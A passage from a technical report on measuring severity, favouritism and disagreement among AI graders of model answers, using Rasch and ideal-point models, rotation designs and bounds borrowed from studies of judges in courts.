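Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, used a severity term to keep a leaderboard fair. GIM is a set of 820 reasoning problems from Meta. Five graders (two versions of Gemini Flash, along with Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B) marked answers from 53 test configurations, nearly all of them a candidate at a particular reasoning setting. Patel and colleagues converted each score, a fraction between 0 and 1, to logits and fitted this model:

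*score in logits = discrimination × (ability − difficulty) + leniency + noise*

Each problem has its own discrimination and difficulty, and each candidate has their own ability. Each grader has a single leniency, and the five leniencies are constrained to sum to zero because only differences between graders can be estimated from the data.

The graders' raw leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. After the adjustment, ability estimates from any single grader's marks differed from the five-grader estimates by about 0.13 logits on average. No candidate moved more than three places on the leaderboard.

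That error is small on a leaderboard that spans about 3 logits. However, most of the printed 95% intervals extend only about 0.05 logits either side of the estimate, which would be too narrow for a candidate marked by only one grader. The adjustment has already removed uniform leniency, so the remaining error must come from noise or from graders treating particular problems or candidates differently. All these comparisons use the five graders' joint estimate as the standard, so a preference that all five share would not show up.

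Sunkavalli found much larger differences in the essay-scoring audit, which followed a plan fixed before data collection. From the most lenient grader to the most severe, the spread was 219 points on the scale from 0 to 1,000, or 2.72 logits. The graders' correlations with the human marks gave no sign of this spread. (The size of a logit depends partly on how the researcher fits the model, so Sunkavalli reports points as well, and comparing 2.72 directly with the GIM figures would be unwise.)

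In a second collection, of English essays, the AI graders' average marks varied much more than those of human markers. Two trained people had marked every essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the AI graders' averages differed by 15% to 33%. This is partly because the gap between the two most extreme of eleven graders will usually be larger than the gap between two people. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the AI graders' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

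The table shows severity estimates for seven of the graders as a percentage of the score range. A negative number means the grader was more severe than the human markers.

| Grader | Brazilian essays | English essays, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0% | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3% | −11.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.5% | −16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6% | −21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7% | −31.4% |
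| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7% | −17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9% | −18.4% |

Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient grader in Portuguese and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most severe, but in English Llama was slightly more severe than Claude. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the language, scoring guide, type of essay and human standard all changed at once. Some graders' severity also changed considerably when they were asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same Brazilian essays. Rewording the scoring guide barely changed the order of the graders in Portuguese but changed it substantially in English.

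Severity also changes between versions of a model. On the Brazilian essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than the original Nova Lite. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted scores by more than chance would explain, in no consistent direction. A severity estimate therefore applies only to the grader version, prompt and kind of answer used to measure it.

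The Rasch model did not fit these data well. A standard measure of fit, which should be near 1, ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Values this low mean the scores were more predictable than the model expects, here because each grader's five sub-scores for an essay moved together. One likely reason is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every sub-score. Sunkavalli checked the severity results against simple averages, which put the graders in the same order. This check was possible because every grader had marked every essay. If some marks were missing, the severity estimates would depend much more on the model.

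Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which graders agreed best with people, and found no change beyond what chance could produce. However, the test could have detected only large reversals.

Sachdeva and Boudol measured severity on a scale that human raters had already set. Nine language models answered ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, and severity meant reluctance to choose the more hateful option. All nine were less severe than the median human rater, so they called comments hateful more readily. When Sachdeva and Boudol extended the test to 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability. The comments were written by people, so the pattern may not hold for graders of AI answers.

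### Severity that varies with the answer

The models so far assume that a grader is equally severe towards every answer. This assumption fails, for example, when a grader compresses its scores, rating weak answers too high and strong answers too low. Its average severity could then be zero even though most of its scores are wrong.

The Brazilian essays seem to show strong compression, but regression to the mean can look the same. On average, the graders gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by those same human marks, which contain errors. The bottom fifth therefore includes some decent essays that a human marker scored too low, and any independent grader would tend to score those higher. The reverse happens at the top.

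Two people marked each English essay, so Sunkavalli could avoid this problem by sorting the essays by the first person's marks and comparing the graders' marks with the second person's. The first person's errors then affect the sorting but not the comparison. All eleven graders still showed compression on two of the four sets, but it was absent on a third and reversed on the fourth, a set of long stories. Compression is therefore real for some kinds of essay, and the Brazilian figures probably overstate it.

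A single correction for severity can't undo compression, because it adds the same amount to weak and strong answers. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a more flexible model:

*grader's underlying score = slope × human underlying score + effects of other features*

A slope below 1 means the grader compresses its scores, so they rise more slowly than human scores. The other features can include length, formatting or tone. The model needs some human scores to estimate the slope.

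Choi and colleagues' results may suggest the same thing. They compared the estimated quality of answers given the top score with that of answers given the bottom score. On the text tasks, the gap in quality was between 0.96 and 3.19 times as wide for the AI graders as for people, and nearly always wider. They interpret a wider gap as insensitivity, meaning that it takes a larger difference in quality to move the grader from its lowest score to its highest. The result is ambiguous, though, because the model assumes the same overall spread of quality for every grader. A grader that rarely gives its lowest and highest scores will therefore show a wide gap, whatever the cause.

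Severity can also vary with the criterion or the subject. Sachdeva and Boudol allowed the severity of each of nine language models to vary across the ten questions. Of the 90 resulting adjustments to the models' overall severity, 30 differed significantly from zero. All nine models were more likely to label a comment as hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but they were mostly less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the questions about severe content more literally than people do.

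They then did the same for the group that each comment targeted, using 5,990 comments, and found that 82 of 126 adjustments were significant. All nine models were readier to see hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most were more reluctant with comments about gay people. The more capable models were generally more reluctant with comments about Black people, and the less capable ones readier. A single severity score would average over these differences, which are closer to what an ideal point measures because they push verdicts in different directions depending on the content.

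### Several biases in one regression

Researchers can extend severity models by adding terms. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a general method at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They treat each score as the visible result of an underlying continuous value. In the simplest version, that value has two parts:

*underlying value = overall average + grader effect*

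The model also estimates cut-off points that turn the underlying value into a whole number from 1 to 10. A researcher can add terms for the candidate, the question and the length of the answer. An interaction between grader and candidate measures favouritism, and one between grader and question shows which questions graders systematically disagree on.

The estimation is Bayesian. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a grader effect as negligible if all of its plausible values lie within about 0.18 logits of zero. A shift of 0.18 logits changes a probability near 50% by less than five percentage points. By that standard, hardly any of the essay graders would count as equivalent to the human markers.

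All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but provide no evidence about real graders. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which also uses simulated examples, presents the same kind of framework and adds "what if" calculations, such as estimating how well graders would agree if their systematic biases disappeared.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combined comparisons and single scores in one model, in which a candidate has the same ability in both kinds of data. The formula for comparisons extends the Bradley-Terry model with terms for the order of the answers, their length and a grader's affinity for particular candidates. It has no severity term because a grader's severity affects both answers equally and cancels. The formula for single scores is the many-facet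 Rasch model, which includes severity.

Katoch and colleagues fitted the combined model to MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that GPT-4 had graded. Adjusting the ranking reversed the order of about one pair of candidates in ten. Longer answers had an estimated advantage of 0.163 logits (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268). The estimate for answer order was −0.165, in favour of the second answer. The researchers present this as a confirmed bias, but their printed interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. The interval is not centred on the estimate, which a missing minus sign on the upper limit would explain. They report no severity estimates, and a single grader's scores could not provide one, because a more severe GPT-4 and uniformly weaker candidates would produce the same scores.

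Such a regression corrects only for the biases that the researcher included. If graders reward confident wording and the regression has no term for it, the effect becomes part of the candidates' estimated ability.

### What is left after the adjustment

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* looks at the disagreement that remains after the Rasch model accounts for severity. The study covers 1,600 summaries that people and 17 small open-weight graders scored for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the people and another to the graders. For each summary and criterion, they compared the actual scores with the scores the model predicted. They call the average size of the gap "residual hardness", and it is high when raters disagree in ways that severity can't explain.

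People and AI graders agreed moderately on the quality of the summaries, with a correlation of 0.37. They agreed less on which judgments were hard, with a correlation of only 0.15. When the analysis included only the larger graders and the human experts, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for hardness.

Measurement noise probably explains some of this weakness. An average gap over three or eight people is noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The differences between criteria are harder to explain this way. The researchers called a judgment hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its group. For consistency, 75% of judgments were hard for the graders, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the graders and 57% for people. Small graders seem to have particular trouble checking a summary against its source,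 which an overall severity score would not show.

### Ability and taste

Two graders may disagree because they give weight to different things or because one of them misreads the answers. A grader that passes a wrong solution to a maths problem may give little weight to correctness, or it may give correctness a lot of weight but have missed the mistake, and the verdict is the same either way.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations. It estimates how much weight 19 graders give to 87 attributes of an answer, such as correctness and following instructions, first using each grader's own reading of the attributes and then using the majority's. Averaged over the graders, the correctness of the final answer had 4.29 times the weight of a typical attribute on the graders' own readings and 3.26 times on the majority's. Graders therefore seem to give correctness more weight than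 the majority's reading suggests, and some of their apparent disagreement about its importance is disagreement about which answers are correct.

The weight on the quality of the answer's strategy rose instead, from 3.20 to 3.88. Good strategies tend to produce correct answers, so the model may shift weight from correctness to strategy when its information about correctness gets worse. The individual weights are therefore less trustworthy than the general point.

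Models that estimate each grader's ability from agreement with the panel are especially prone to confusing unusual taste with carelessness. Graders with either trait agree less with the others, so the model assigns them a low discrimination. It would do the same to an expert grader that was the only one to notice a subtle error.

### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Researchers often summarise a grader with a reliability coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently a set of scores separates good answers from bad ones. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that this coefficient may provide little information about the grader.

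Zhu built 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might contain. Because Zhu had constructed the answers, the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them and returned usable verdicts on 180. It was wrong on 4.72% of the checklist items. Nearly all its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

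KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, measures whether answers that satisfy one item on the checklist also tend to satisfy the others, which depends mainly on the answers. It was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect grader would have looked just as unreliable as Haiku. In simulations with Haiku's error rate held constant, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers more varied in quality.

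Zhu applies this criticism to Choi and colleagues. They calculate reliability as

*variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + estimation error)*

and interpret a value below 0.7 as a sign that a grader lacks the basic ability to do the job. Suppose the estimation error is 0.3. If the variance in quality is 1, reliability is 0.77 and the grader passes. If the answers are more alike and the variance is 0.5, reliability falls to 0.63 and the same grader fails. Choi and colleagues' comparisons between graders on the same answers are less vulnerable to this objection than their fixed cut-off.

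High agreement can also mislead, because graders can agree while using a scale that does not work as intended. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, language models agreed well with one another on whether a comment called for violence, at 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the step terms in the Rasch model were out of order for that question, so a higher response did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment.

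### What an ideal-point model would add

None of these studies analyzes graders' verdicts on answers with the kind of ideal-point model used for courts. Aldahoul and colleagues fitted such a model to language models' votes, but those votes were on cases, cast in the role of justices.

The nearest relative is a model by Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, which predicts each grader's choice between two answers. Leaving out changes to the prompt, it is:

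*log-odds of choosing A = sensitivity × panel's preference + grader's lean towards A + noise*

The model assigns a panel preference to each pair of answers and a sensitivity to each grader. Ba and colleagues use it to predict when a panel's majority vote is likely to be wrong. On a set of chatbot answers with up to 17 graders, the majority disagreed with the human label 34% of the time. In the half of the items with the lowest predicted risk of error, it disagreed 20% of the time.

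Ba and colleagues multiply a grader's sensitivity by an item's number, which resembles the βθ term of an ideal-point model, but they require sensitivity to be positive. Apart from noise and any general lean towards A, all graders must therefore favour the same answer to a given item and can differ only in how strongly they favour it. The model cannot represent one grader that prefers caution and another that prefers bluntness.

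A model that could represent both severity and taste would add the two together:

*log-odds of a pass = α + βθ − severity*

As with judges, α and β describe the answer, θ describes the grader, and β can be positive or negative. In the example at the start of this section, α is 0 for both answers, and β is 1.10 for the cautious answer and −1.10 for the blunt one. θ is 1 for the grader that prefers caution and −1 for the grader that prefers bluntness. The lenient grader has a θ of 0 and a severity of −1.10. These values reproduce all eight probabilities in the table.

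Sunkavalli has released the full grid of essay scores, which would be a reasonable dataset for trying an ideal-point model adapted to ordered scores. The interaction between graders and essays accounts for about 15% of the variation in that grid. The model could show how much of that interaction follows a common pattern and how much is specific to individual pairs of grader and essay. If the pattern were strong, a researcher could read the essays with the largest positive and negative β to find out what the graders disagree about.

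The line might measure something other than taste. If some graders compress their scores more than others, graders will disagree most about very weak and very strong essays, with those that compress more scoring the weak ones higher and the strong ones lower. The model would then give weak essays a β of one sign and strong essays a β of the other, and θ would measure compression. A researcher could detect this by comparing β with an independent measure of essay quality, such as a second human mark. The researcher would also need to check whether θ merely separates capable graders from erratic ones, the same doubt that arose about the language models in the role of justices.

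## Comparing judges who receive comparable cases

The models described so far rely on cases that several judges or graders have decided. Trial courts rarely produce such cases, because a trial judge usually sits alone. Many graders in products also score answers that no other grader scores. Researchers can then compare only averages, and the comparison is fair if cases are assigned at random.

### What random assignment does

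Suppose a court assigns each new case to one of two judges by lot, so that neither can expect more serious cases than the other. Each judge's average sentence still depends on the mix of cases they hear, but the expected mix is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one average from the other. The remaining difference comes from the judges' general severity, any tendency to be harsher or more lenient on the particular kinds of cases this court hears, and chance.

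Judges with small caseloads can differ in their averages by chance alone. Two identical graders that would each pass half of all answers will have pass rates about 6 percentage points apart, on average, if each marks 100 answers, and about 0.6 points apart if each marks 10,000. Raw averages therefore exaggerate the differences between judges, and a careful study estimates how much of the spread exceeds what chance would produce.

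Organisations often assign cases randomly only within groups. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) describes how the US Patent Office first sends an application to a unit that specialises in its technology. Within the unit, the choice of examiner is effectively random. Comparing a drug examiner with a software examiner would partly mean comparing drugs with software, so the fair comparison is between examiners in the same unit at the same time.

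### Sentencing before and after the federal guidelines

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) used random assignment to study a reform of sentencing in US federal courts. Before November 1987, judges could choose almost any sentence within very wide legal limits. The reform introduced guidelines that placed each offender in one of 258 boxes according to the offence and the offender's criminal record. The longest sentence in a box was about 25% longer than the shortest, and judges could depart from the range only in limited circumstances.

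Anderson and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same district office. Their statistical model estimates how widely the judges' severity varies and accounts for the many cases that end without prison time. The expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences was 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap shrank by about a third as a percentage but only by a fifth in months because sentences became longer, with the average implied by these figures rising from about 29 months to about 35.

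It is less certain that the guidelines caused the fall. Random assignment gives judges comparable cases within each period, but not across the two periods. Congress also introduced mandatory minimum sentences in these years, and Anderson and colleagues did not measure differences between prosecutors, whose choice of charge can determine whether a defendant faces a minimum of five years or ten.

This definition of disparity covers only variation that depends on who decides the case. Many people considered it unjust that federal law treated crack cocaine differently from the same amount of powdered cocaine, but this difference was not a disparity because it did not depend on the judge. Guidelines that led every judge to make the same mistake would reduce disparity to zero. A detailed marking scheme could likewise remove disparity among graders by leading them all to make the same mistake.

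### Judges' race and gender in civil rights suits

Researchers can also use random assignment to compare groups of judges. In *Trading Diversity?*, Copus, Hübert and Pellaton (2024) studied 264,889 civil rights cases before 545 judges in 20 federal district courts. They asked whether a case ends differently when it goes to a woman or a judge of colour instead of a white man appointed by a president of the same party.

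Federal courts usually assign cases randomly within a division of a district, and litigants can sometimes choose the division where they file. Copus and colleagues therefore compared only cases filed in the same division in the same year. They removed kinds of cases that they suspected the courts had not assigned randomly, then tested the remaining assignments and found that they looked random.

Among Republican appointees, cases that went to women or judges of colour were 2.2 percentage points less likely to settle and 1.2 points more likely to end in a win for the defendant than cases that went to white men. Among Democratic appointees, there was no statistically significant difference. The effects among Republican appointees are small, but slightly larger than the estimated effects of assigning a case to a Republican appointee instead of a Democratic one (1.6 and 0.9 points, the second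 not statistically significant). Earlier studies had mostly found that women and judges of colour decide such cases more liberally.

The courts assigned cases to judges at random, but the judges' race and gender were not random, so the result does not mean that being a woman makes a Republican appointee more conservative. Copus and colleagues suggest that the appointment process explains the result. If Democratic senators value diversity more than Republicans do, a Republican president can get them to accept a more conservative nominee by choosing one who would make the courts more diverse.

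For this reason they did not adjust for the judges' ideology, although most earlier studies had. In their hypothetical example, liberal women rule for plaintiffs 65% of the time and liberal men 60%, while conservative women do so 30% of the time and conservative men 25%. Among judges of the same ideology, women rule for plaintiffs 5 percentage points more often than men. But if 20% of the women and 40% of the men are liberal, women rule for plaintiffs in 37% of all cases and men in 39%, so a plaintiff would do slightly better with a randomly chosen man.

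The same choice arises with graders. Someone who wants to know whether one company's graders are more lenient than another's could adjust for the size of the models, but a team choosing one of those graders needs the unadjusted difference in leniency.

### How much disagreement an average can hide

Two judges with the same average may decide every case alike, or they may disagree about most cases in ways that cancel out. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* works out how much any two judges could disagree, given their averages.

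Take one judge who would grant 30% of the cases in a court and another who would grant 50% of the same cases. Let *x* be the share that both would grant. The first judge alone would grant 30% − *x*, and the second alone would grant 50% − *x*. Adding these gives the share on which they disagree:

*disagreement = (30% − x) + (50% − x) = 80% − 2x*

The overlap *x* must be between zero and 30%, because the first judge grants only 30% of cases. The judges therefore disagree on at least 20% of cases and at most 80%. The table shows both extremes for 100 cases, as well as the result if the two judges' decisions were unrelated.

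| | Largest overlap | Unrelated decisions | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grant | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Only the first judge grants | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Only the second judge grants | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Neither grants | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| **Disagreement** | **20** | **50** | **80** |

If two judges have grant rates *p* and *q*, the lower bound on how often they disagree is the difference between the rates. The upper bound is *p + q* or *2 − p − q*, whichever is smaller. (If the rates add up to more than 100%, the judges must both grant some cases, which limits how often they can disagree.) If both judges grant 50% of cases, the bounds are 0% and 100%, so the grant rates provide no information about how often they disagree.

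Fischman checked the bounds using two Supreme Court justices who heard the same cases. In the 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. These averages are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. The justices actually disagreed in 41%, which is close to the lower bound, but the rate need not be close to it for other judges.

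Fischman then turned to judges who sit alone. In 2003, the immigration court in New York decided 2,593 asylum claims from Chinese applicants who had applied on their own initiative rather than as a defence against deportation. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims.

The same figures give a minimum error rate, if every claim has exactly one correct outcome. If the law required the court to grant 40% of the claims, a judge who granted 89% must have decided at least 49% of their claims wrongly, and a judge who granted 2% at least 38%. Fischman averaged these minimum error rates for every possible correct share and found that the judges must have decided at least 20% of the claims wrongly, whatever the correct share was. The calculation can't show which judges were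 wrong.

More information about the cases can narrow the bounds. Suppose two graders each pass half of a set of answers, which is half computer code and half essays. The first grader passes 80% of the code and 20% of the essays, and the second does the opposite. The overall pass rates are consistent with disagreement on anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers, but the graders must disagree on at least 60% of each type, and therefore on at least 60% of all answers.

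### A second judge as a check

Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, found another way to detect hidden disagreement, using appeals by people whom Canada had refused refugee status. One Federal Court judge first decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the claimant gets a full hearing before another judge, who approves or rejects the appeal. Judges are assigned almost at random in both rounds.

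Suppose judges A and B each approve 20 of every 100 claimants in the first round. At the full hearing, 12 of A's claimants win but only 6 of B's. If A and B had approved the same people, the same number should have won. A must therefore have approved at least 6 eventual winners whom B would have rejected. B approved the same number of people overall, so B must also have approved at least 6 losers whom A would have rejected. That makes at least 12 disagreements per 100 claimants, although the difference in approval rates is zero. (The numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that second-round judges treat a case the same way whoever approved it first.)

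In the 2017 study, Norris combined this idea with a detailed statistical model and estimated that judges with equal approval rates disagreed about 13% of claimants. On average, an equally severe colleague would have rejected 58% of the claimants whom a judge approved. Norris later found, under weaker assumptions, that judges disagree on at least 17% of all appeals, about two and a half times the minimum that existing methods gave.

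Disagreement on 17% of appeals is high for a court whose average approval rate is 14%. Two judges who each approved a random 14% of appeals would disagree on 24% of all appeals. If two judges each approve 14% and disagree on 17%, they agree to approve only 5.5%, about a quarter of the appeals that at least one of them approves.

Judges who receive comparable cases might disagree because they hold different values or because they misread the cases. Norris's 2017 evidence suggests misreading is the main cause. Judges also became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year.

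### When assignment is not random

All of these results depend on comparable caseloads. The usual check is a balance test, which compares the judges' cases on features that were fixed before assignment. If one judge's defendants have much longer criminal records than another's, and chance would rarely produce such a difference, the assignment probably wasn't random.

*How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) shows that balance tests can fail. It looked for random assignment in Philadelphia's eviction court by comparing cases heard in the same courtroom in the same month, week, day or hour. Under every grouping, caseloads differed in ways that chance would almost never produce. Grouping cases by courtroom, day and whether the parties had lawyers improved the balance, but left only 30% of the cases, with a median of three per group. The study therefore does not attribute the differences to individual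 judges.

Many studies of US federal appeals courts rely on a long-standing assumption that the courts form their three-judge panels at random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, were the first to test this systematically. They collected data on more than 10,000 panels, involving 775 judges, that sat in the 12 regional courts between 2008 and 2013. They then simulated more than a billion random panels from the same judges and compared how Republican appointees were distributed across the real and simulated panels.

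In several of the courts, the real panels did not look random. Chilton and Levy report roughly 97% confidence that chance alone can't explain the overall pattern. They suspect the cause is ordinary scheduling rather than manipulation, since courts space out judges' sittings, work around holidays, accommodate semi-retired judges and replace judges who have a conflict of interest. Their test concerns which judges sit together. A court could form its panels non-randomly and still assign cases to those panels at random.

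Caseloads can also stop being comparable after cases are randomly assigned. Asylum applicants in Fischman's data were more likely to withdraw or abandon their claims when they drew a judge who rarely granted asylum. Fischman counted those claims as refusals, because dropping them, as many studies do, would have made the remaining caseloads no longer comparable.

### Is a harsher judge harsher in every case?

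Economists call a pair of judges "monotonic" if the harsher judge is at least as harsh as the other in every case. The harsher judge then refuses everything the other refuses, and some further cases. The share of cases on which they disagree equals the lower bound, which is the difference between their refusal rates. If two monotonic judges have the same refusal rate, they decide every case alike.

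Researchers often rely on this assumption when they use judges to study the effects of decisions. Suppose a lenient judge detains 30% of defendants before trial and a strict judge detains 50%. If the judges are monotonic, they would disagree only about the 20% of defendants whom only the strict judge would detain. Any difference in later reoffending between their caseloads must come from detaining that 20%, provided the judge affects reoffending only through the decision to detain.

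Now suppose that the strict judge alone detains 30% of defendants and the lenient judge alone detains another 10%. Detention raises reoffending by 10 percentage points in the first group and by 30 points in the second. These detentions raise the overall reoffending rate by 3 percentage points under either judge (30% × 10 = 10% × 30), so both judges' defendants reoffend equally often. A researcher who assumed that the judges were monotonic would conclude that detention has no effect, although it increases reoffending in both groups.

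When judges hear the same cases, researchers can see violations of the assumption. Thomas was more conservative than Ginsburg overall, but in 4% of the cases in Fischman's data he cast the liberal vote and she cast the conservative one. Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* measures violations this way on judicial panels, though panel members may influence one another's votes. When judges sit alone, researchers can check whether the judge who is harsher overall is also harsher within each type of case.

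Another test compares judges with the same average detention rate. If they are monotonic, they would detain the same people, and if judges affect defendants only through that decision, their defendants should fare equally well afterwards. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) develops a formal test of the two assumptions together and applies it to pretrial detention in New York. If such a test fails, it doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Norris tested whether judges were monotonic in the Canadian appeals and rejected the assumption.

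If an assumption fails, the study may still be valid, because Frandsen and colleagues show that weaker assumptions can be enough. One of these is roughly that judges who are more lenient overall also tend to be more lenient in any given case. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how to test it.

Graders are unlikely to keep the same order of leniency across tasks. In Sunkavalli's audit, the order of the essay graders changed between Portuguese and English. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five graders on one benchmark and among the harshest on another.

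### Bounds for graders that work alone

Fischman's bounds apply to a log in which each answer was graded by one randomly assigned grader. In the example at the beginning of this report, grader A passed 70% of its answers and grader B passed 50%. With random assignment, the two would disagree on between 20% and 80% of answers if both graded all of them. If every answer deserves either a pass or a fail, and the graders share the work equally, at least 10% of their verdicts are wrong.

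This use of the bounds is only a proposal. For new answers, a team can do better by sending some of them to a second grader. If the graders disagree on about 30% of 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points either way, much narrower than a range from 20% to 80%. The bounds are most useful for old logs, when the answers are gone or a company has withdrawn the grader.

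### Rotating the graders

Random assignment makes graders comparable, but chance still adds noise to candidates' scores because one candidate may get more of the lenient graders than another. Zhu and colleagues remove most of this noise by making the graders take turns. With five graders, the first marks the first answer, the second marks the second, and the sixth answer goes back to the first grader. Their method, CyclicJudge, comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing, rather than from research on courts.

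Their model of a candidate's score is:

*score = panel average + question effect + answer effect + grader offset + residual*

The panel average is the average score all the graders would give the candidate in the long run. The question effect reflects how hard a question is for that candidate, and the answer effect reflects how much its answers to the same question vary. The grader offset is how far a grader's scores for the candidate lie above or below the panel average. The offsets add up to zero, so they cancel if every grader marks equally often. The residual contains everything else, including noise and a grader's reactions to particular questions.

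Suppose there are *n* questions and the budget allows *B* verdicts on each. A, G and R are the variances of the answer effect, the grader offsets and the residual. The table shows how much each arrangement adds to the variance of the candidate's average score. It omits the variation between questions, which is the same for every arrangement. The last column uses the estimates for Qwen 2.5 7B as a candidate on MT-Bench (A = 0.266, G = 0.947, R = 1.486), with *n* = 80 and *B* = 5.

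| Arrangement | Added variance | Qwen on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen grader marks everything | G + (A + R) / *nB* | 0.951 |
| All five graders mark each answer | (5A + R) / *nB* | 0.0070 |
| A random grader marks each answer | (A + G + R) / *nB* | 0.0067 |
| Graders take turns | (A + R) / *nB* | 0.0044 |

With a single grader, G isn't divided by anything, so adding questions doesn't reduce it. Giving each answer to all five graders removes G, but five verdicts then cover only one answer instead of five. Random assignment and rotation both cover five answers, but random assignment leaves some luck in who marks them, which rotation removes. On MT-Bench, rotation reduced the variance by about 27% to 40% compared with random assignment.

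Rotation needs no more verdicts than using a single grader. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it costs the same only if all the graders have the same price. Their budget also covers only the grading. For the same number of verdicts, rotating among five graders requires five times as many answers from the candidate as having all five grade each answer. The extra answers could be expensive if each one is a long conversation.

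Zhu and colleagues tried the method on MT-Bench and on MindEval, a set of 50 simulated therapy sessions. The same five models served as candidates and graders. Before comparing arrangements, they tested whether the choice of grader mattered. All five graders had marked every answer, so differences in case mix could not affect the result. The test divides the variation between graders' averages by the variation expected from noise. The ratio is near 1 if the graders are interchangeable. It ranged from 446 to 659 on MT-Bench and from 200 to 1,280 on MindEval.

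With hundreds of answers, even a trivial difference can produce a high ratio, so the size of the offsets is more informative. On MT-Bench, the offsets had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1 point on the ten-point scale, depending on the candidate, while the two best candidates' panel averages were only 0.03 points apart.

The researchers then drew 5,000 random subsets of the MT-Bench data and checked how often each arrangement's top candidate differed from the full panel's.

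| Arrangement | 5 verdicts per question | 50 verdicts per question |
|---|---|---|
| One grader marks everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random grader marks each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five graders mark each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Graders take turns | 20% | 0.2% |

The single grader barely improved with ten times as many verdicts. On MindEval, it chose a different winner from the panel about 20% of the time. The other three arrangements always chose the same winner as the panel, so rotation had no advantage over random assignment there.

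These figures measure agreement with the panel, not accuracy. Rotation, like any averaging over graders, only dilutes one grader's favouritism and does not reduce a preference that all five share.

### What to randomise and record

A team that runs several graders should assign answers to them at random. Sending hard answers to the most capable grader, or sending overflow to a cheaper one at busy times, gives the graders different mixes of answers. If the team has to assign some types of answer differently, it can randomise within each type and compare graders only on answers of the same type.

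A team that prefers rotation should shuffle the questions first. Otherwise the rotation may line up with the order of the test set, so that one grader gets all the geometry questions. Running a separate rotation for each candidate ensures that each grader scores every candidate about equally often.

The log should record the question, the candidate, the grader's exact version and prompt, the time, and the group within which the team randomised. It should also record features of the answer that existed before grading, such as its length, language and topic, so that the team can run a balance test and narrow the bounds. The team should send a small random share of answers to a second grader.

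When a call fails, the log should keep the original assignment, the failure and the replacement's score. Suppose a grader refuses to score violent stories and the system passes them to another grader. If the log shows only which grader gave the final score, the first grader's caseload will look less violent than the one it was assigned.

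## Testing favouritism when every grader marks every answer

In a crossed grid, every grader marks every answer, so all the graders have the same case mix. Differences between their marks therefore cannot come from differences in the answers. Rotation and random assignment equalise the case mix only on average.

Courts rarely have every judge decide every case, so Partridge and Eldridge had to send judges the same case files to get such data. A researcher studying AI graders only has to pay for the extra verdicts.

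When graders give scores, a grader's average over the whole grid shows how severe it is compared with the others, and a candidate's average shows its quality as the panel judges it. What remains in the cell for one grader and one candidate, after accounting for both averages, is the interaction between them. Favouritism shows up in this interaction.

### Four model families in one grid

Awuni and colleagues used a crossed grid to test whether graders favour their own family, meaning models that one developer releases under the same name. They chose four families whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No grader marked its own answers, so any favouritism had to be towards other models in the grader's family.

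The researchers took 194 prompts from three public test sets. For each prompt, the four families' answers form six pairs, and every grader compared every pair twice, once in each order:

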